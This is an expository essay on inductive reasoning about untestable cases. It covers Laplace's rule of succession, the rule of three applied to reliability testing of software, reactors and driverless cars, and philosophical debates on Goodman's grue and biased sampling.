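# Extrapolating from tested cases to untestable ones, by induction and by trust in experts

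## What is the difference between an untested case and an untestable one?

Induction is inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. In philosophy's usual example, every raven examined so far is black, so we infer that the unexamined ones are too. Doctors reason this way from the patients in a drug trial to their own patients, and engineers from girders they have loaded to breaking point to the ones they are about to install. Often somebody checks the conclusion soon afterwards, but sometimes nobody can, or nobody can before a good deal depends on it. People then tend either to extrapolate from what they have observed or to trust an expert's answer.

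The population is the whole group that the conclusion covers, here all ravens. The sample is the part of the population that someone has examined, so its members are the examined cases and all other ravens are unexamined cases. Projection is inferring that a property found in the examined cases also holds in the unexamined ones. Its simplest form is enumerative induction, which the philosopher of science John Norton describes in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002) as inferring "all As are B" from "some As are B". If the sample includes the whole population, no projection is needed. Norton repeats a textbook example from the nineteenth-century logician Jevons, who checked that each known planet moves round the sun from west to east and concluded that all the known planets do. This is a deduction, so it carries none of the risk that arises when a conclusion covers even one unexamined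 case.

A more modest inference concerns only the next raven. In *Knowledge and induction*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) imagines an observer who has seen a long run of black ravens and now holds another one in an opaque box. Her evidence that this bird is black is better than her evidence that all ravens are, because the general claim can fail in more ways. Suppose she can infer nothing about the colour of female ravens from the colour of males. The probability that all ravens are black is then the probability that all the males are, multiplied by the probability that all the females are. If each is 0.95, the product is only about 0.90. Pruss argues that she may therefore know that the bird in the box is black before she knows that all ravens are.

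Why should we trust either inference at all? In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked why, if the bread he had eaten had nourished him, he should expect the same of the next loaf, which only looks similar. Abstract reasoning cannot show that it will nourish him, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. We can conceive, for example, of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot show it either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, and supporting that assumption with more experience is circular. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents this as a dilemma and surveys attempts to escape it on either side. A significant number of philosophers have concluded that the dilemma cannot be escaped.

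Hume's argument, if it succeeds, counts equally against every induction, so it gives no reason to prefer a conclusion drawn from ten thousand ravens to one drawn from two. Yet people have to choose between better and worse inductions every day. Hume himself remarked that eggs look as alike as anything does, but that nobody expects them all to taste the same. Norton's main complaint about enumerative induction is that two inductions of the same form can support their conclusions to very different degrees, and nothing in the form shows which is stronger. A chemist who melts one pure sample of a metal learns a lot about the rest of that metal, while a pollster who questions a thousand people in one town may learn rather little about the country. The question here is therefore which inductions are better than others, and why, leaving aside whether anyone can justify induction as such. The Stanford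 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, in the edition before Henderson's, calls this the "characterization problem" and says that it seems to have no rewarding general answer, though it has some interesting partial ones.

Ravens also figure in a different puzzle, Carl Hempel's paradox. Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, derives it from two plausible principles about evidence. The odd result is that a white shoe confirms that all ravens are black, because it is neither black nor a raven. That puzzle is about which observations support a generalisation, whereas the subject here is how far a generalisation reaches beyond the observations that support it.

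### Why it matters that nobody can look

Pruss's raven in the box is untested, but the observer is about to open the lid and will find out within seconds if her prediction is wrong. A case is untestable if nobody can examine it before having to rely on a conclusion about it, even if it will be tested later. A flood will test a new dam thoroughly, for example, but the people downstream need to know whether the dam will hold before the flood comes.

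Both inferences run from a string of black ravens to another black raven, but they differ in what happens after a mistake. Formal learning theory, a mathematical approach that judges methods of inquiry by whether they arrive at the truth, makes this difference clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two methods for an ornithologist who examines ravens one after another. With the bold method, she concludes from the first black raven that all ravens are black, and keeps to this until she finds one of another colour. With the sceptical method, she never goes beyond what the evidence entails. The bold method eventually settles on the right answer whatever ravens she finds. The sceptical method fails if all ravens are black, because she never concludes that they are.

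This is a respectable argument for generalising, and it does not need Hume's assumption that nature is uniform. But the ornithologist may never be certain that she has reached the right answer, even when she has, and the argument works only for ravens that she eventually sees. The encyclopedia entry notes that some non-black ravens might stay hidden for ever, in which case "all ravens are black" would fit every observation and still be false.

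Someone who generalises too hastily about ravens they haven't examined can correct the mistake by examining more of them. With an untestable case, that check is impossible or comes too late, so the reasons for the conclusion have to be good enough beforehand.

### What puts a case out of reach

Sometimes a case is untestable because the test would need too many trials. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-science" for questions of fact that science cannot answer. He considered estimates that put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year. To measure that rate directly, he wrote, one would have to build something like 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. Over those ten million reactor-years, one would expect a single accident.

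Other tests would be feasible but too dangerous to run. To find out whether a drug protects people against a bioterror agent, researchers would have to expose people to the agent. *Animal Rule Information*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes regulations the agency published in 2002 that let it approve such a drug if well-controlled animal studies show that it is reasonably likely to benefit humans. The manufacturer must still show in people that the drug is safe, so only its effectiveness is extrapolated from animals.

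Some cases can't be tested before a decision is made because their outcomes lie too far in the future. At Olkiluoto in Finland, the company Posiva has dug a repository for spent nuclear fuel more than 400 metres deep in the bedrock. Its design must keep the waste isolated for at least 100,000 years, according to Republic World's *Finland’s Onkalo Repository* (2026). In August 2026 the Finnish nuclear safety authority, STUK, found that the facility met the safety requirements for an operating licence after assessing both its long-term safety and its decades of operation, according to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026). The repository had its licence by late October, though Deutschlandfunk's *Finnland* (2026) gives no date for the start of operations.

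Waiting would eventually settle the Finnish question, but it would never settle how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that their government did not adopt, because we can observe only what happened under the policy it did adopt. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, point out that questions about the effects of policies can rarely be resolved for this reason. Comparing the deaths expected with a mask mandate and the deaths expected without one does not isolate the mandate's effect, because a severe outbreak also makes a mandate more likely. A forecaster who thinks that masks save lives might therefore still expect more deaths in the scenarios with a mandate.

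In other cases, the test changes the thing being tested. Striking a match to see whether it lights uses it up, so a manufacturer can't test the matches it sells. With people, the change is harder to see. A restaurant kitchen that expects an inspector on Tuesday is probably cleaner that day than usual, but diners want to know how clean it is on other days.

These obstacles overlap, and some are harder to remove than others. More money can pay for more trials, and a better laboratory method may make it possible to answer a question that was untestable ten years earlier. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had confused questions that science can never answer with questions that merely exceed present knowledge. The complaint is fair, but the distinction makes little difference to someone who has to decide this year.

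Someone extrapolating from tested cases needs to know whether the obstacle to testing also makes the untested case different. An unopened box hides the raven inside without changing it. A real emergency is too dangerous to stage, and it also differs from a drill in ways that may affect how people and machines perform. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an extreme example, the colour "grue", which applies to examined things if they are green and to unexamined things if they are blue.

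### Two routes past the tested cases

There are two ways to draw a conclusion about an untestable case from tested ones. One is to generalise about the things themselves. Posiva's fuel will sit in canisters of iron and copper, packed in bentonite clay and surrounded by rock. Scientists can study how each of those materials behaves under conditions they can observe, then project the findings from decades to millennia. The animal studies that the FDA accepts work in the same way, except that they project from one species to another.

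Most of the people who live near the repository have presumably not done this. A resident might reason that STUK is competent and its past judgements on nuclear safety have been sound, so its judgement on this matter is probably sound too. She generalises about STUK's reliability and then trusts its judgement, without needing an opinion about copper.

Trusting an expert is also an inference, with the same structure as the argument about ravens. The population is all the answers the expert gives, and the sample is the answers that somebody has been able to check, which make up the expert's track record of right and wrong answers. We project correctness instead of blackness. Since every checked answer so far was right, we infer that the unchecked ones are right too, including the answer that the repository will hold. The same reasoning applies to a thermometer or a statistical model, which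 also has a track record. Calibrating it means checking its readings against answers known independently of it.

In *Of Miracles*, Hume argued that we trust testimony only because we have observed that people usually tell the truth and that the facts usually agree with their reports. Our confidence should therefore vary with the track record. He thought that a hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred with a single exception justify fairly strong assurance.

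An everyday example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* shows what such a record needs. A friend says that he has a new puppy. He has said similar things before, and each time the listener could go to his house and see the animal. She therefore has a sample of his reports about pets that she checked herself, without relying on anyone else's word. It matters that these reports are all about pets, because the same friend may be unreliable about politics, and a record that combined the two subjects would mislead her about both. Somebody has to decide which answers belong in the same population, whereas the population is fairly obvious with ravens.

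Philosophers disagree about whether trust in testimony rests on induction. Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and more recent writers classed as non-reductionists in the encyclopedia entry, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has some reason for doubt, much as she believes her eyes. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems entitled to believe the answer without knowing anything about the stranger's past. Critics reply that the same rule would entitle her to believe an anonymous blogger. Whatever ordinary trust rests on, a person who believes an expert because the expert has been right before is making an induction from past answers, and a presumption in favour of both experts doesn't help her choose between them when they disagree.

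Trust in experts has the same problem as induction, because an expert's track record contains only answers to questions that could be tested. If an expert predicts the colour of the raven in Pruss's box, her answer is checked within seconds and joins her record, but her answer to an untestable question stays out of it for as long as the question stays untestable. Karger and colleagues asked highly accurate forecasters, from a group with good results on matters such as elections and economic output, to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their record was a reason to listen to them, but it came from questions that events had settled, and the record alone could not show whether the same skill carried over to questions that events would not settle.

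## How much can a long run of successful tests show?

Suppose that the testable and untestable cases are all drawn at random from the same source, like ravens from one enormous cage. Working out how much a run of successful tests shows is then mostly arithmetic. Even under this favorable assumption, a perfect record supports some conclusions much better than others, and it does little to rule out a rare disaster.

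### The next raven and all the ravens

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the classic answer in the eighteenth century. Let p be the proportion of ravens in the cage that are black. The ornithologist doesn't know p, so Laplace gave her a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before she looks. For a given p, the chance of drawing n black ravens in a row is pⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, that chance is 1/(n + 1).

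You can see this without calculus. Suppose n + 1 points land at random on a line. One of them is the marker, and each of the others counts as a black raven if it lands to the left of the marker. All n ravens are black only if the marker is the rightmost point. Each point is equally likely to be the rightmost, so the probability that all n ravens are black is 1/(n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + 1 black ravens in a row is 1/(n + 2). Once she has seen n of them, the chance that the next is also black is the second figure divided by the first:

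(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. The rule is for someone who knows only the count of past successes, and he added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

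The same division gives the chance that all the ravens are black. If the cage holds N ravens and the first n were black, it is

(n + 1)/(N + 1)

An ornithologist who has examined 1,000 of 10,000 ravens and found them all black can be about 99.9% sure that the next one will be black (1,001/1,002), but only about 10% sure that all 10,000 are (1,001/10,001). A simple check supports the second, surprisingly low figure. If exactly one of the 10,000 ravens were white, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it nine times out of ten, so not finding it is very weak evidence that it isn't there.

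Most practical conclusions are about more than the next raven but fewer than all ravens. After n ravens, all black, the chance that the next m are all black is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, that is 99% for the next ten and almost exactly 50% for the next thousand. A long run of successful tests is therefore good evidence that a much shorter run will also succeed, but it gives only about even odds that another run of the same length will.

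If the population is infinite, Laplace's formula gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero however many black ravens anyone sees. Rudolf Carnap's systems of inductive logic gave the same result. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he defended this by arguing that an engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the next bridge, not everywhere and always. That is reasonable for one bridge, but less reassuring for a part that a manufacturer will fit to millions of cars, because somebody is relying on a very long run of further cases.

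### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Laplace's ornithologist counts the black ravens and ignores the order in which they came. This assumes that the order carries no information, an assumption the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti named exchangeability. If it holds, two black ravens and a white one are equally probable in each of their three possible orders.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. If a gambler knows that a coin is fair, its tosses are independent, and he learns nothing about the next toss from a hundred heads in a row. Draws from a cage of unknown composition are exchangeable but not independent, because each black raven drawn is evidence about the rest. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown proportion p, with some prior over its values. Laplace's whole set-up,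 except his choice of a uniform prior, therefore follows from indifference to order.

The assumption that untested cases are like the tested ones can easily be wrong. A ball bearing wears, so its ten-thousandth hour isn't equivalent to its first, and each hour without failure may bring failure closer. The assumption is also wrong if the untested cases come from a different source, and more tests from the original source can't correct for that.

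After a thousand black ravens, the choice of prior hardly affects the chance that the next raven is black, but it largely determines the chance that all 10,000 are. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that puts more weight on proportions near 0 and 1. With his prior, the chance that the next raven is black rises from 99.90% to 99.95%, while the chance that all 10,000 are black rises from 10% to about 32%.

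Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had by then made a more radical proposal, in papers published from 1919 onwards. They observed that scientists come to believe general laws, and that no prior spread smoothly over all the proportions can explain how. They concluded that a law must start with its own probability above zero. Suppose the ornithologist gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly, as Laplace did. After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that all 10,000 are black is about 92%. With a prior of 0.1% it would be about 55%, and with a prior of 50% it would be 99.9%.

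The change is so large because a run of 1,000 black ravens is certain if the law is true, but has a chance of only 1 in 1,001 under the evenly spread alternatives. Seeing the run therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the law by about 1,000.

This answers Laplace's problem, but the starting probability cannot come from counting ravens, and the same method works for any hypothesis that fits the sample. If somebody gave a starting probability of one in a hundred to "all the ravens are black except the last ten", a thousand black ravens would raise it in the same way. Jeffreys wanted simpler laws to have higher priors. Perhaps they should, but that is a belief about what the world is like, and the ornithologist has to hold it before she starts counting.

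Formal learning theory can justify surprisingly ambitious conclusions without using priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an inquirer who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations can refute either hypothesis, because the swans seen so far might all be exceptions. The inquirer can still be sure of eventually settling on the right answer by picking a colour and switching whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far are the other colour.

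In *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Hanti Lin considers a harder version of the raven problem, in which non-black ravens may stay hidden forever, so no method can reach the truth in every possible world. He therefore sets a weaker standard. Roughly, a method should reach the truth in almost all possible worlds (in a topological sense of "almost all"), do so in as wide a range of worlds as it can, and never abandon the truth after reaching it. Lin proves that some methods meet this standard, and that any method that does must eventually infer from an unbroken run of black ravens that all ravens are black, and can never infer from such a run that some raven is not black.

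That is an argument against both the sceptic and the person who expects luck to turn, but it doesn't establish how many observations are enough. A method that is bound to be right eventually may still be wrong after a million ravens, and an engineer who has to approve an aircraft needs a guarantee that holds after a stated amount of testing.

### No failures so far

Statistics can supply one. Suppose that a machine has the same unknown probability p of failing on each trial, and that it has passed n trials without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the run, set that chance equal to 5%:

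(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For the ornithologist's 1,000 black ravens the bound is 0.3%, or about 30 non-black ravens in the cage of 10,000. Nobody needs a prior to calculate it, although strictly the 95% describes how often bounds made in this way turn out to be correct, and is not the probability that this particular one is. (With Laplace's uniform prior, the two come out almost the same.)

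The bound falls slowly, because making it ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Aviation engineers commonly require that a flight-critical system in an airliner fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single unit, or about 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night.

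In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the calculation for a target ten times stricter. They used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million hours. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. A single failure is also poor evidence about a rate. Testers would need to see about three failures to tell this system from one ten times worse with tolerable chances of error, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

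Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if engineers start with no strong belief about a system, and it then runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is about one half. The ornithologist had the same odds on her second thousand ravens. These engineers would therefore need to see a billion hours of safe operation before they could expect even odds of another billion.

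### Shortcuts

Engineers have tried to get round this by extrapolating the trend in reliability as programmers find and remove bugs. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. On a logarithmic scale the improvement was close to a straight line, which would reach the required reliability once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs very rarely cause failures, and by the same trend, finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing.

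Another way to seek ultrareliability is to install three separately written programs and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two go wrong together. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, joint failures should happen about three times in a hundred million hours. But suppose the programmers tended to make the same mistakes, and the true rate of joint failure is one in 100,000 hours. A year-long test would probably reveal no joint failures. The engineers might then conclude that the programs fail independently, and estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times lower than the real one.

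John Knight and Nancy Leveson found evidence that programmers do make the same mistakes. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These joint failures could be observed only because the programs were unreliable enough, and Butler and Finelli point out that this is a general limit on such experiments. An experiment can discredit the assumption of independence for mediocre software, but it can't confirm that assumption for software that almost never fails.

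Testing is easier when a system makes few decisions, because the rule of three depends on the number of trials rather than the hours of operation. A flight-control computer takes in ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than it does in normal use. If a system received one input a day, and a tester could run and check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target would take about 1.3 years. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, which cancels much of the time saved.

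### Eight billion mice

Weinberg had encountered the same problem two decades earlier, outside software. He called some questions trans-scientific, meaning beyond the power of science to answer, for several reasons. Some subjects, such as the behaviour of a particular person, vary too much, and some questions turn out to concern values. Most relevant here, a sound experiment could answer some questions, but nobody could ever afford to run it.

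Weinberg's example of 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years, if anything, understates the testing needed. By the rule of three, having no catastrophic accidents in that time would only show that they are rarer than three in ten million reactor-years. To support the estimate of one in ten million, the reactors would have to run without an accident for 30,000 years. Engineers instead arrived at the estimate by listing the chains of component failures that could lead to an accident and combining the components' known failure rates. Weinberg thought such calculations suspect, partly because nobody can prove that the list is complete.

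The mice are a harder case. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

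The experiment needs so many mice because they mutate even without radiation. The experimenter has to detect a slight excess over a background rate that varies by chance, rather than watch for a first failure. Detecting an excess half as large takes about four times as many animals, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. Weinberg's figures fit this pattern. He estimated that a dose about 30 times higher would require around 10 million mice, which is 800 times fewer.

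If the experiment found nothing, it would show only that any effect is probably below a certain size. He wrote that no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is totally harmless. He returned to the subject in *Science and Its Limits*, with the example of how much cancer is due to a tenth of natural background radiation. The law requires a regulator to set a limit even without an answer to that question.

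### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare enough per mile to be hard to measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an account of their study, gives the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) equates this to more than 12 years of continuous driving for a fleet of 100 cars. Paddock said in a statement reported by Fortune (2016) that the most any developer had managed by then was about 1.3 million miles.

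By the end of June 2026, ten years later, Waymo's driverless taxis in several American cities had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not settle their question, because their figure assumes that nobody dies. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. A single death raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report a separate rate for deaths.

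Injuries, however, are common enough to compare. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone over the same distance on the same kinds of streets. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for humans, a reduction of 82%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large.

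Waymo has a stake in these figures, but the insurers' research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found much the same in a smaller sample. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the institute counted 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers across 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's rates for all crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

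Some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This probably explains some of the gap, though not most of it. In a study cited by Waymo of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

So the mileage does show that, on average, these cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on the city streets where they have been driving. But that average depends on which miles are included. In Austin, according to Clubic, the institute found 4% more crashes of all kinds than among human drivers, despite the large overall reduction. Waymo also pools the miles driven by successive versions of its software, because each version has too few miles to analyze separately. This treats the versions as exchangeable,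 although Waymo changes the software to make it behave differently. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a statistical result.

Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic the next day. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May because of similar incidents that spring and resumed it in July after making changes.

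Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zone and the cars hit nothing, so the incident would not have appeared in the injury figures even if they had covered freeways. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a related complaint in September. He said that company dashboards of total safety figures can play down unusual situations and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

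An average can hide a serious danger that arises only in rare conditions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one mile in every 100,000 runs through an active construction zone, and that a car injures somebody on one in ten of those miles. That would add only one injury crash per million miles to the car's overall rate. Waymo's present rate would rise to 1.67, still less than half the human figure.

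More miles of ordinary driving would do little to answer the construction workers' question, and California has asked for different evidence. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV will review its freeway ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

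## When does being examined make a case unlike the rest?

Most lobsters in the sea are dark blue or brownish green, and cooking turns them red. Someone who has seen many lobsters, but only cooked ones in seafood restaurants, concludes that all lobsters are red. The philosopher Frank Jackson used this example in his 1975 paper *Grue*.

If a diner has been served many lobsters and all of them were red, Laplace's rule would make her almost certain that the next one will be red. That is about right for the next lobster on her plate, but it is no guide to the color of lobsters on the seabed, because she is served only cooked lobsters, and cooking turns them red.

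Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of mistake through a much odder example, a word whose definition distinguishes examined cases from unexamined ones.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman published the puzzle in 1946 with marbles, and in 1955 gave it its famous form with emeralds. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody has examined it, or if it is blue and nobody has. (Goodman's own definition used a date, so that "examined" meant examined before that date. Many later writers drop it.) Every emerald that anyone has examined is green. Every one of them is therefore also grue. That gives two arguments:

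- Every examined emerald is green, so all emeralds are green.
- Every examined emerald is grue, so all emeralds are grue.

The two arguments have the same form, and both start from true premises about the same examined emeralds. But their conclusions conflict for every unexamined emerald, because an unexamined emerald is grue only if it is blue. With a suitable definition, the same evidence would also "support" the conclusion that all unexamined emeralds are pink, or soft, or radioactive.

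Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions examination depends on which words one starts with. He was answering the natural complaint that "grue" mentions examination and "green" doesn't. Let "bleen" mean blue and examined, or green and unexamined. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and examined, or bleen and unexamined, and would find "green" the contrived word.

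Probability theory doesn't separate the two conclusions either, just as it didn't separate "all the ravens are black" from "all except the last ten". Sober notes in *No Model, No Inference* that both hypotheses imply the examined emeralds will be green, so seeing that they are green doesn't change the odds between them. The preference for green must therefore have another source, which Sober thinks is beliefs about the world, perhaps that emeralds share a physical structure and that this structure fixes their colour.

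### Would it have been green anyway?

One family of answers treats grue as an unusual case of an ordinary statistical fault. On this view, projection is sound only under the independence condition, that whether a case has the property does not depend on whether it was examined. Cameron says in *Randomness and Mr. Goodman's Paradox* that the definition of "grue" guarantees that any sample we could collect is biased with respect to it. It has been difficult to say exactly what "depend" means in the independence condition.

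T. E. Wilkerson made the basic point in a two-page note in 1973. If all emeralds are green, the grue ones are exactly those in the sample. Concluding that all emeralds are grue is then like concluding that all emeralds are in the sample because every sampled emerald is. But Wilkerson left "depend" undefined, and this point isn't enough to explain the lobster case. Cooking both turns a lobster red and brings it to the diner, whose looking at it doesn't change its color.

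John Moreland offered a definition in a talk in 1974, which he published two years later:

Cr(sampled | F) = Cr(sampled | F and G)

Cr is a person's credence, or degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the vertical bar means "given that". F is the kind of thing she is studying, such as emeralds, and G is the property she hopes to project, such as green. The two sides are equal if learning that an emerald is green wouldn't change how likely she thinks it is to be in her sample.

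Suppose she is about to examine 1,000 emeralds, picked at random from 10,000, and expects nine in ten emeralds to be green. Any given emerald has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and learning that it is green doesn't change that chance. But she expects about 900 grue emeralds in the sample (the green ones) and about 900 outside it (the blue ones). Learning that an emerald is grue therefore raises the chance that it is in the sample from 10% to 50%, so grue fails the test that green passes.

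Moreland's condition concerns only what a person believes. He accepted that someone with different beliefs about how the sample arose might reasonably project "grue" and not "green". The condition is also too lenient. If it has never occurred to the diner that cooking affects colour, her credences satisfy the equation even though she is wrong about the colour of lobsters.

Suppose that all the examined Fs are G and also share some further feature H. On Jackson's condition, we may conclude that all Fs are G unless we know that the examined Fs would not have been G if they had lacked H. For emeralds, H is being examined. A green emerald in a jeweller's tray would still have been green if nobody had ever looked at it, but it would not have been grue. For lobsters, H is being cooked, and the cooked lobsters would not have been red if they had been left uncooked. So we may not conclude that all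 emeralds are grue, to use Goodman's invented word, or that all lobsters are red, as the diner did.

Jackson's condition doesn't deal with emeroses, which Donald Davidson discussed in 1966. An emerose is an examined emerald or an unexamined rose. All the emeroses anyone has examined are green, and each would have been green even if nobody had examined it, so the condition allows us to conclude that all emeroses are green. But that would make every unexamined rose green. Examination affects whether an emerald belongs to the group, because an unexamined emerald is not an emerose. In *Confirmation and the Nomological* (1980), Jackson and Pargetter therefore revised the condition to cover the group as well as the property. We must reasonably believe that the examined emeroses would still have been both emeroses and green if nobody had examined them. The inference fails this condition because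 we know they wouldn't have been emeroses.

Peter Godfrey-Smith then found a small change that defeats the revision. Let an emerose be either an emerald, examined or not, or an unexamined rose. An examined emerald would now still be an emerose, and still be green, if it had not been examined. Yet the conclusion that unexamined roses are green is as silly as before.

His own proposal, in papers from 2003 and 2011, is to look for a confounding property, one that explains why the examined cases are G and that some other members of the group lack. If such a property exists, the sample doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not anyone knows about it. Cooking is the confounder for the lobsters, so the diner's ignorance no longer excuses her inference. Being an emerald is the confounder for both kinds of emerose.

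Jared Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, objects that this rules out many good inferences. Someone sees hundreds of crows, all black, and concludes that all crows are black. The crows she saw are black because they are rich in melanin, and a few albino crows are not. So there is a confounder, and by Godfrey-Smith's standard the hundreds of crows gave her conclusion no support. That can't be right, because a careful reasoner can still be unlucky. There is almost always some explanation for why the examined cases have a property, so the condition comes close to requiring that a good induction have a true conclusion.

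The objection seems correct, and comparing the two animals suggests what went wrong. A crow's melanin had little or nothing to do with whether she saw it, so she might have found an albino on a longer walk. The diner, however, saw only cooked lobsters and would never have come across a blue one, even after many more dinners.

### Picking cases and looking at them

Warren's own theory, published in 2023, distinguishes how an investigator picks cases from how she inspects them, since either can spoil the result. Neither method may change the group or which of its members have the property. As an example of breaking this rule, he describes an X-ray machine that instantly gives lung cancer to everyone it scans. A doctor who used it to survey the population would find that everyone had the disease.

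The method of picking must also be able to reach the whole group, or nearly all of it. That is, she could have picked any member by applying the same method a little differently, with the world otherwise much as it is. This requirement rules out generalizing about Godfrey-Smith's emeroses, because a rose counts as an emerose only while it is unexamined, so nobody can examine one that counts. It also rules out the reasoning of a geologist who collects thousands of emeralds, all in North America, and concludes that all emeralds are in North America. A test of what would have happened otherwise would not reveal her mistake, because each stone would have been there even if she had not collected it.

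Even so, Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that no condition about what would have happened if the cases had not been examined can block every bad projection. They describe each person in a sample so precisely that nobody else fits the description, join the descriptions with "or", and add "or is left-handed" at the end. Everyone in the sample has the resulting property, and would have had it without being sampled. But projecting it to everyone outside the sample implies that all of those people are left-handed.

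Warren answers this with two further requirements. No outside evidence may suggest that the unexamined cases differ, and the premises may not rest on a projection that such evidence has already blocked. The first requirement rules out projecting "fits one of the precise descriptions", because we know that nobody outside the sample fits any of them. The second rules out projecting a longer property that the sampled people have only because they fit one of the descriptions.

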